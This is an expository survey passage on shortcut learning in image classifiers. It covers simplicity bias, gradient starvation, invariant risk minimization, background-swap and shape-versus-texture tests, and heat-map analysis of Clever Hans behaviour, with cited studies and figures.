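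A network can learn to rely on a cue as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image, using a fixed position and colour for each of the ten categories, to protect pictures from unauthorised use in training. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images recognised only 15.56% of ordinary test images, compared with 94.01% for one trained on the originals. When the researchers moved the pixel changes onto images of other categories, the network's answers matched the pixel's category 72.43% of the time. The objects were still recognisable, since a network trained on the original images classified 99.52% of the altered ones correctly.

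### Equally useful cues

In most datasets, some cues predict the label better than others, which makes a model's preference for one cue hard to interpret. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) removed that difference in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by building training sets in which several cues always changed together. For example, every image with the first label might show a large white square at one angle, and every image with the second label a small red ellipse at another. A model could reach 100% accuracy using colour, shape, size or angle alone.

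The researchers then tested the networks on every combination of these properties, including those that never occurred in training. A network that used only colour would get all the colours right and, with three labels, score 33.3% on each of the other properties. Two of the three types of network had almost exactly these scores. The third, a small ResNet, also relied mainly on colour but picked up some information about size, shape and angle. Ten runs from different random starting weights gave much the same ranking of cues. When the researchers left out colour, the networks relied mainly on size.

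On photographs of faces where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these three cues did not fully account for the networks' perfect scores on combinations seen in training. Scimeca and colleagues concluded that the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

### Simplicity bias

Colour is easy to compute from pixels, while shape requires combining many of them. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules even when more complex ones fit the data as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by counting the cuts needed to separate the labels along a cue. If all cows have values above zero and all camels have values below it, one cut is enough. If the camels lie in a middle band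 with cows on both sides, separating them takes two cuts.

Suppose two cues both predict the label perfectly, but one separates the labels with a single cut and the other needs two. A network with one hidden layer trained on such data provably ends up relying almost entirely on the one-cut cue. Its weights on the two-cut cue barely move from their random starting values. This holds even when the labels lie much closer together along the one-cut cue than along the other, so that a tiny change to the input could flip the answer.

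In their experiments, they trained networks on data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive of the label. To test which cues the networks used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling all 249 complex cues made no difference to how well the networks separated the labels, while shuffling the simple one reduced them to chance. When the researchers removed the simple cue before training, networks given the same number of examples scored 100% using the complex cues, which they had not learned when the easier cue was available.

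Image networks did the same when Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard networks scored 100% using only the digit, though one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

Simplicity bias can even lower a network's score on held-out data from the collection it was trained on. In another experiment, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and every complex cue was right 100% of the time. Networks of six sizes all relied on the simple cue and scored about 94% to 95% on held-out data. Averaging the answers of several networks didn't remove the bias in these experiments, because all of them had learned the same cue.

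Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to make the contrast extreme. Counting the cuts each cue requires is easy only when someone has built the cues, which isn't the case for photographs of cows. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had been limited to partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They gave a rigorous account of the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

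Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. Scimeca and colleagues argue that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes findings that networks favour simple functions even before training, when their weights are random. But the training procedure also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a procedure that learns different cues at a more even pace. Each image contained a digit and a misleading pixel. Muon was better at learning the digits when the pixel was bright, but ordinary gradient descent was better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue and simplicity bias helped the network learn it.

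### Gradient starvation

In the two-cue example, the weight on the animal cue stopped growing because the ground cue had already made the model confident. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones and named this effect *gradient starvation*. The usual classification loss produces a large gradient for images the model gets wrong and almost none for images it confidently gets right. Once one cue is enough to classify an image, that image contributes little to learning anything else.

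*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let *z₂* be how strongly the trained network responds to a weak cue and *s₁* the strength of another cue. The strong cue starves the weak one if

d*z₂*/d(*s₁*²) < 0

so that strengthening one cue reduces the response to the other. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network when two cues of unequal strength occur partly in the same examples. The cow example behaves in the same way. If the ground is *k* times as strong as the animal and training stops at 99% confidence, the animal's weight is 4.6/(*k*² + 1). That is 2.3 when the cues are equally strong and 0.045 when *k* is ten.

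The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores instead of large weights. A network then can't reduce its loss much further by becoming more confident in one cue, so it can learn from other cues too. The researchers tested it by training a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the about 162,000 training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The researchers had to tune four settings for this version of the method.

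Spectral decoupling needs training images in which the cues differ at least a little. It couldn't help in the cow example, where ground and animal agree on every training image and the weights stay at ten to one under any penalty on the score. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes simplicity bias as having no known generic solution. It proposes training a network, identifying the directions in its weights that matter most, and training again while blocking those directions, which forces the network to find other cues. In an artificial test with extreme simplicity bias, this method made the network learn more varied cues.

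### How far exceptions and more data help

Real datasets usually contain exceptions, such as the 50 animals on the wrong ground among the 1,000 cows and camels. A model that relies on the shortcut misclassifies these images, so they keep producing large gradients after the ordinary images have stopped. Whether that is enough to correct the model depends on how many exceptions there are.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a case where the true rule compares two inputs. The label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. A third input matches the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. Neither of the first two inputs predicts the label on its own, so a network has to learn them together, but it can use the third directly.

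A network with one hidden layer provably learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut then suppresses the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even after the network has seen enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

More exceptions can change the outcome. In simulations, the true rule eventually caught up when λ was large enough. Some units in the network then computed the true rule while others still computed the shortcut. This division matters for methods that retrain only a network's last step.

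A simplified version of the theory shows how much the number of exceptions matters. Confidence in the shortcut first grows to log((1 − λ)/λ), the right level for a cue that errs in a fraction λ of cases. The true rule then grows at a rate of

*R* = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

*R* is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%, so the true rule grows about 20 times more slowly with 0.1% exceptions than with 5%. LaBonte and Muthukumar derived this for a single idealised unit and have not proved it for a whole network. Their model also receives new examples at every step, whereas a large network trained repeatedly on the same data can memorise the exceptions, which then stop producing gradients.

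More data can help as well, but only up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of that description, in bits, is

*L* + *N* × *H*

*L* is the length of the rule's description, *N* is the number of training images, and *H* is the average length per image of the corrections to the rule's predictions. A shortcut has a small *L*, so with few images it gives the shortest total description, even if it makes more mistakes. As *N* grows, the corrections add more length, and a complex rule that predicts better gives a shorter total despite its larger *L*.

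Suppose the ground rule is right 80% of the time and the animal rule 90%. Correcting the ground rule then takes about 0.72 bits per image, and correcting the animal rule about 0.47. If the animal rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it needs fewer bits in total after about 40,000 images. But if the ground rule is right 95% of the time, correcting it takes only 0.29 bits per image. The ground rule then takes fewer bits both to describe and to correct, and adding more images from the same collection won't change that.

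Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues closely followed the theory's predictions (a correlation of 0.976). They also found a case where more data did harm. The watermarks were complicated but very predictive within the training data. Networks relied most on the digits at intermediate dataset sizes, then shifted to the watermarks once they had enough images to learn them.

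### Why held-out scores can't separate the rules

In these experiments, the researchers could identify the networks' cues because they controlled the cues and could vary them separately at test time. An engineer with only one dataset usually can't do this. If two rules give the same answer on every image in the dataset, they make the same mistakes on any held-out split of it. If they are also equally confident in those answers, they have the same training loss.

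If the two rules disagree on a small fraction of images, their accuracies can differ by at most that fraction. If they disagree on one image in a thousand, a held-out test of 1,000 images contains one such image on average. A bigger test set helps to count the disagreements. But if the shortcut is right more often than the object rule, as when the ground predicts the label 95% of the time and the animal 90%, a bigger test only shows more clearly that the shortcut is more accurate.

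The training sets of Scimeca and colleagues have four cues with three values each, but contain only three of the 81 possible combinations. A network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape agree on all three, and differ only on combinations missing from the training set. The data fits both tasks, so only the people who gathered it know whether the network was meant to name colours or shapes.

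The 2020 study of underspecification found that this also happens with real data. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes the related argument that training a language model to predict text gives the same gradients whether the model has learned what tends to occur together or what would happen if someone intervened.

Underspecification is compatible with simplicity bias, even though models that behave differently can't all have learned the same simplest rule. Several rules can get the same held-out score, so something other than the score determines which one a network learns. When one cue is much easier than the rest, as colour was for Scimeca's networks, almost every run learns it. If several cues are about equally easy, which one a network learns may depend on its random starting weights.

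A held-out score can even rise as a model gets worse at its task. This would have happened in the experiment where Stojnić and colleagues tied JPEG settings to object categories.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose an engineer has images from two places, A and B. Arjovsky and colleagues call such sets, each gathered under its own conditions, *environments*. The animal rule is right 90% of the time in both. The ground rule is right 95% of the time in A, where cows rarely leave the pasture, but only 70% in B:

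| Test images | Ground rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 95% | 90% |
| B alone | 70% | 90% |
| Equal numbers from A and B | 82.5% | 90% |

The ground rule scores higher on A alone, but the animal rule scores higher on the equal pool, so ordinary training on both environments now favors the animal rule. If more than 80% of the pool comes from A, the ground rule scores higher again.

Comparing the two places also shows something the average does not, which is that the animal rule is equally reliable in both and the ground rule is not. This is useful because the object isn't always the better cue in pooled data. In a test called Colored MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so reading the digit correctly gives the recorded label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time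 in one training environment and 80% in the other. Colour is therefore the better guide in both environments and in any mixture of them, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

*Gradient Starvation* reports that ordinary training scored 23.7% on that test. A network trained on grey images, which could not rely on colour, scored 73.0%. Averaging over the two training environments could not have revealed the problem, but comparing them does, because colour's reliability drops from 90% in one to 80% in the other.

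### Searching for the rule that stays the same

Arjovsky and colleagues designed *invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, to make use of such differences. It divides the model into a representation Φ and a last step *w* that turns the representation into an answer. If R_e is the average loss in environment *e*, IRM looks for the Φ and *w* that

minimise Σ_e R_e(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that *w* is the best possible last step for Φ in every environment separately

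Colored MNIST shows why this condition excludes colour. If Φ contains only colour, the best last step *w* treats it as a cue with odds of 9 to 1 in the first environment and 4 to 1 in the second. No single *w* is best in both, so this Φ is not allowed. If Φ contains only the digit's shape, the right odds are 3 to 1 in both environments, and the condition holds.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version fixes *w* at 1 and adds a penalty for each environment, equal to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to *w*. A gradient of zero means that no small change to *w* would reduce the loss in that environment. In the *Gradient Starvation* comparison, IRM scored 67.1% on the reversed colours, close to the score of the network trained on grey images.

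This score needs qualifying because, as the paper acknowledges, every method in the comparison had its settings tuned on the test environment. In practice, an engineer doesn't have the test environment and would normally choose settings by held-out accuracy on the training environments. There, a rule based on colour is right about 85% of the time, while a rule based only on the digit can't exceed 75%. Choosing settings this way would therefore reject a model that IRM had successfully trained to ignore colour.

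A network trained with spectral decoupling did about as well on the same test, at 68.4%, without labels showing which environment each image came from. It still used colour. On blank coloured images, its predictions followed the colour just as an ordinary network's did, but with less confidence, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. This works if the reliable cue is the one that ordinary training neglects, which the experiments with Muon show is not always the case.

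### When stability misleads

Two environments may not be enough to expose every shortcut, because a rule that combines two shortcuts can be equally accurate in both. Suppose the images in A and B also carry a camera mark that is right 70% of the time in A and 95% in B, the reverse of the ground, and that the three cues make mistakes independently. Ground and mark then agree on 68% of the images in each environment, and when they agree, they are right 97.8% of the time. A rule that follows them when they agree and follows the animal when they don't is right 95.3% of the time in both A and B.

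This rule is more accurate than the animal rule and equally stable across the two environments, so IRM would prefer it. In a third environment, where ground and mark are each right only half the time, it would be right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the animal rule. Including that environment in the training data would have shown that the combination is unstable. But each additional accompanying cue makes more such combinations possible, and excluding them takes more environments. A cue that is equally reliable in every available environment, perhaps because the same photographers took all the pictures, passes the test even without being combined with other cues.

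IRM also has to know which images belong to which environment. Suppose that someone has mixed A and B in equal parts and lost the record, and that animal and ground again err independently. The same pool could have come from two quite different environments:

| Possible origin of the pool | Animal rule | Ground rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% |
| B | 90% | 70% |
| Alternative A | 95% | 82.5% |
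| Alternative B | 85% | 82.5% |

In the pool from either pair, both rules are right on 74.25% of the images, only the animal rule on 15.75%, only the ground rule on 8.25%, and neither on 1.75%. The two pools are identical in everything that concerns the cues and the label, yet the stable cue is the animal in the original pair and the ground in the alternative pair. No method can tell from the pooled cues and labels alone which cue to trust, however many images the pool contains.

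Other traces in the images, like those Liu and He's networks used to tell which collection an image came from, might help to restore the split, but clustering may sort the images by animal or by ground instead. The traces can also do harm, because a network that can tell the environments apart can learn a separate shortcut for each, as happened with the watermarks in Marty and colleagues' experiment. Choosing between the possible splits requires knowing how the images were assembled or assuming in advance which cues are stable.

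## Tests that change the image and keep the object

A single image collection may not show which cue a network relies on, but researchers can make or find the pictures that the collection lacks. They take an object that the network recognises, change something that doesn't define the object, such as the ground it stands on, and check whether the network's answer stays the same. This doesn't require access to the network's internals.

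If accuracy falls, the network may have relied on whatever changed. But the editing may have damaged the picture, or the object may have become harder for anyone to see. Sometimes several things change together, as in the cross-dataset tests of 2011, where the cars, photographers and labelling habits all differed. The better tests therefore include a control, such as putting pictures through the same editing without the change being tested, or showing the test pictures to people.

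### Familiar animals in new places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with a commercial recognition system that labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". To measure the problem, the paper uses pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in one spot to take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes from one picture to the next, and no photographer chooses the framing.

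They used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal, taken at 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures taken at ten of the places on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same ten places and on pictures from nine of the other places. The places are all in one region, so their animals and plants are much the same.

The classifier got 19.06% of the images wrong at familiar places and 41.04% at new ones. When the researchers trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. It is hard to tell how much of the original gap the scenery caused. Cropping cut the gap from about 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new places was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Cropping also enlarges small animals, which would help anywhere. The remaining gap could come from background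 left inside the crop, or from differences in lighting, distance and camera, since some cameras used infrared and others a white flash.

Training on four times as many pictures from the same places raised accuracy on images cropped to the animal by less than three percentage points at new places. Beery and colleagues estimated that a classifier needs 500 examples of an animal to reach a certain error rate at familiar places and 10,000 to reach it at new ones. The lines they fitted for this estimate follow the data only loosely, so the factor of 20 is rough.

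Object detectors lost much less, with an average precision of about 77% at familiar places and 71% at new ones. The cameras take up to five pictures in a row, and when the researchers judged each series by its most confident box, average precision was about 85% at both kinds of place. Finding an animal seems to carry over to a new place better than identifying it.

*WildIng* (2026) extends the comparison across continents by adding camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to the American images. This test is harder but less specific, because the vegetation and the animals change along with the place.

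### Swapping the background

Editing software can change the background without changing the object. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures.

Pasting leaves ragged edges and other flaws that alone could confuse a network, so the researchers made two versions. In one, the new background came from another picture in the same group, so a bird might get a different bird's background. In the other, it came from a picture in a group chosen at random. Both versions contain these flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network relied on the right kind of background.

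They tested several networks, including two copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. One had trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine groups:

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same group | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random group | 76.3% | 75.6% |
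| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two networks were equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but when the background was of a random kind, the one trained on the nine groups lost 14.3 points and the one trained on ImageNet lost only 6.0. Across all the networks tested, the loss was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine groups. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's finer categories or larger number of images explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

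Without the control, the new backgrounds would seem to explain the ImageNet network's entire 20-point drop (96.2% to 76.3%), but accuracy drops 14 points even when the new background comes from the right group. Some of that 14-point loss may still come from the background, since a fish in a net and a fish on a reef belong to the same group, but much of it probably comes from pasting the object onto a new image.

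The same problem affects the paper's finding that about 35% of images need their background for a correct answer. The researchers counted an image as needing its background if the network recognised the original but not the same object pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself may have made some of those objects unrecognisable.

Backgrounds contain a lot of information about objects. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, classified 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. A network can learn this information without depending on it when the object is visible. Among the ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to be better at classifying pictures from the background alone, but also to lose less accuracy when the background was wrong.

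Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would fool the network. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's group instead of the object's. A single insect background could make a network answer "insect" for up to 52% of objects that weren't insects. An opponent who can choose the background can therefore usually fool the network, but these figures don't measure how often it fails on backgrounds that weren't chosen to fool it.

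Training can reduce a network's dependence on backgrounds. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored about 17 points higher on such pictures than one trained on the originals. When shown backgrounds alone, it got 15% right, little better than guessing. But it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

Background tests still show the same weakness. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, a measure of how far apart things are in meaning. Its controls are cut-out objects on plain black, plain white, and random noise with a mix of coarse and fine detail like that of natural scenes. Using three neutral backgrounds is sensible because a network that fails only on black may be reacting to the black.

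### Unusual poses and ordinary rooms

People recognise a chair lying on its back, but photographs on the web mostly show chairs standing up. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their homes in unusual positions. A phone app randomly chose a room, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles. It showed the position with an animated box instead of a picture of the object, so that no example would influence which chair or teapot people picked. The test has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

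Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the categories the two datasets share. Further training on some of the ObjectNet pictures helped only slightly, so the drop is unlikely to be due just to the unfamiliar look of phone photographs.

The drop doesn't prove that the networks had learned shortcuts, because they may have been trained on too few pictures of chairs lying on their backs, like the detector trained only on racing cars seen from behind. The room, the rotation and the camera angle all change, so the overall score can't separate reliance on the background from trouble with unfamiliar angles. Barbu and colleagues recorded all three for every picture, so they could at least compare scores by room, rotation and camera angle.

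ObjectNet does not remove every accompanying cue either. Its makers note that people are more likely to hold some objects than others, that some kinds of object tend to have particular colours, and that all the objects are small enough to move around a house.

### Borji's reanalysis

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that the test mixed up two tasks. Most ImageNet pictures show one object, while ObjectNet pictures often show several, so a network might correctly name a table when the expected answer was the banana on it. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 pictures and gave the networks only what was inside the boxes.

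Cropping raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the published results. When Borji ran his own code on both the full and the cropped pictures, the gain was 20 to 30 points, but his scores on the full pictures were lower than the published ones. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. He calculated that even if cropping added as much as 30 points to the published scores, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

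Cropping may help because it leaves only one object to identify, or because the object then fills the frame as it does in ImageNet. Borji also tried training on the same kind of picture as he tested on, using 1,000 images of ten kinds of object from another collection. A network was right 66.9% of the time with full pictures, 78% with pictures cropped to a box around the object, and 80.3% with the object cut out on a dark background. In this small experiment, the surroundings hurt accuracy more than they helped it.

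Borji also looked through the ObjectNet pictures and concluded that many are hard for people too. Some objects are in dim light or behind a hand, and some have the wrong label. If such pictures were common, the low scores would count less against the networks. But Borji only described examples and did not test how well people did.

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues took pictures from 50 categories that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, cropped them to the object, and showed them to people for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Each person then picked the object's name from a list of 50. The researchers collected 200,382 answers on 4,771 pictures.

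People found ObjectNet about as easy as ImageNet, with a similar spread of easy and hard pictures. In the laboratory, people who had 10 seconds to look got nearly everything right. Borji noticed that both collections contain hard pictures, but these can't explain why networks do so much worse on ObjectNet. Several of the researchers also made ObjectNet, so they had an interest in the result, but the number of answers makes it much stronger evidence than an inspection by eye. Because the researchers cropped the pictures, the result doesn't show how well people cope with clutter.

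For most networks, the gap between the two collections was wider on hard pictures than on easy ones, and larger versions improved mainly on the easy pictures. CLIP was the exception, because its larger versions also narrowed the gap on hard pictures, and it came closest to people. The drop of 40 to 45 points therefore describes the networks of the 2010s and shouldn't serve as an estimate for later ones.

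### Shape against texture

The tests so far changed an object's surroundings or position. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) changed the object's surface to test whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise an animal by its outline or its skin.

*Style transfer* repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One picture made this way has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The test used 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, made only from originals that all four of the tested networks had recognised. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

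The *shape bias* is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. These networks usually classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

This failure differs from calling a cow on a beach a camel, because texture, like shape, is a cue from the object itself. A network that recognises elephants by their skin is using a feature of the elephant, though people rely more on shape.

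Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself was the cause, because a network can do well on it using texture alone. A network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and ignores how they are arranged, still had the right answer among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

They then repainted all the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these pictures, the small-patch network scored only 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0%. That ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the one trained on the original pictures. The same type of network can therefore learn to rely on texture or shape, depending largely on its training pictures.

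The change was also useful in practice. A network trained on both the ordinary and the repainted pictures, and then on ordinary ones alone, did slightly better on ImageNet than one trained only on ordinary pictures (76.7% against 76.1%). Used in an object detector, it raised average precision on PASCAL VOC from 70.7 to 75.1.

### Three objections to the test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argued that the experiment's design had pushed the networks towards texture and the people towards shape.

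The first objection was that the textures included parts of the objects. The pattern for a chair, for example, contained pieces of chairs, with their colours and edges. A network that classified the pattern as a chair might have used the shapes of those pieces.

Style transfer covers the whole picture with texture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all over the image, so it gets more evidence for the texture than for the shape, even if it isn't biased toward either.

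The last objection is that the icons people clicked on were small silhouettes, which may have led them to match the outline in the picture to the outline on the icon, especially when they weren't sure what to look for.

A separate study supports the complaint about the pictures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in pictures from the test. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the answers scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so people often couldn't agree on what the texture was meant to be. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

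Kim and colleagues also criticised how the test calculates shape bias, because it leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. When the convolutional networks in their study could choose from all their usual labels, their first answer matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so the shape bias left out roughly three answers in four.

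### Taking a cue away

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of making two cues disagree, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 pictures from each of the 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the blocks. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up what they call local shape, meaning smaller parts such as a wheel or a face. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths away fine detail but keeps edges sharp, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey.

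Twenty people took the test as well, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
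| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3, a small network for phones | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 28% is evidence against the idea that ResNet-50 recognises objects mainly by texture. Each block in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture, so shuffling the blocks should have had little effect on a network that relied on texture alone. Burgert and colleagues concluded that networks like ResNet-50 depend mostly on local shape.

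Their comparison between cues is uneven, though. They measured that a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Accuracy might have fallen much further if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between blocks, which don't appear in a network's training images.

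Comparing people and networks on the same pictures is safer. When the pictures were smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. So the network depended on fine detail more than people do, even if texture was not its main cue. The 2018 conclusion was too strong, but some of the difference from people that prompted it remains.

ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 62% with a better training procedure and no change to its design. Burgert and colleagues think more varied alterations of the training images probably helped. They also warn that some of these alterations, such as blanking out patches, resemble the shuffling, so training may have prepared the network for this test. Newer procedures don't always help, as MobileNetV3's results show. CLIP scored within about three points of people in every column.

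When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite photographs, where fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns, it depended much more on texture. When they trained it on medical images, it tended to depend more on colour. It is therefore too general to say that CNNs rely on texture, or that they rely on shape.

### Preferring a cue and depending on it

The two tests can give opposite results for the same network without either being wrong. Suppose a network adds 3 points to a category's score when the texture matches and 2 points when the shape matches, then names the category with the highest score. A cat with an elephant's skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network answers "elephant". Texture outweighs shape in every image of this kind, so the network's shape bias is 0%. An ordinary picture of a cat with the texture removed still gets 2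 points for "cat" and none for any other category, so the network answers correctly without texture.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws the same distinction. Testing a model on pictures whose shape and texture conflict shows which cue it follows, but not how much it relies on either cue in ordinary photographs, where the two usually agree.

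Removing one cue at a time can mislead too. The imaginary network also recognises a cat without its shape, because the texture still gives it 3 points. These tests would suggest that the network depends on neither shape nor texture, though it fails when both are missing. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this problem by weakening two cues together. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to zero when only colour remained.

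Kim and colleagues built a test to replace the conflict test, and it measures shape and texture separately. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Its pictures show each cue more clearly than those in the conflict test. Agreement among people was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures from their full list of labels. But the new test uses different objects for the two cues, so it can't show which cue a network would use for an object that has both, such as a cat.

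None of these tests can establish that a network lacks a cue altogether, because a wrong answer may not reveal everything the network is capable of. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* cites earlier work suggesting that a network can encode an object's shape in its intermediate representations even when texture determines its answer.

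## Looking inside the network for what it uses

A network that answers "elephant" when shown a cat with an elephant's skin may still have encoded the cat's outline. To find out, researchers examine what the network computes between the pixels and the answer. They draw heat maps, which estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the answer. They train probes to read information out of the network's representations. They also intervene, changing or removing a piece of information to see whether the answer changes.

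### Dividing the credit among the pixels

A heat map colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the score for a label. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method that works backwards from the score. Suppose the score for "horse" is 4, and two units in the last layer supplied 3 and 1 of it. The method credits them with 3 and 1, then divides each unit's credit among its own inputs in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The credits *R_p* of all the pixels *p* add up to the score:

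Σ *R_p* = *f*(*x*)

The researchers applied this to two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network already trained on other images, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both were very accurate on categories such as horses and cars.

On some horse pictures, the two models' heat maps looked nothing alike. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a line like this, and nobody had noticed.

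The researchers then tested this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the map because they show that the tag alone could change the output.

Researchers call this *Clever Hans* behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

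Since most of the horse pictures had no tag, the classifier must have had other ways to recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for these by using an algorithm to group similar heat maps. Some maps highlighted a horse and rider, some the tag, and others wooden hurdles and other things found around riders, so the classifier did use the animal, but only in some pictures.

Grouping the heat maps also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network needs square images, so software had padded the edges of the photographs, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps from all 20 categories by eye.

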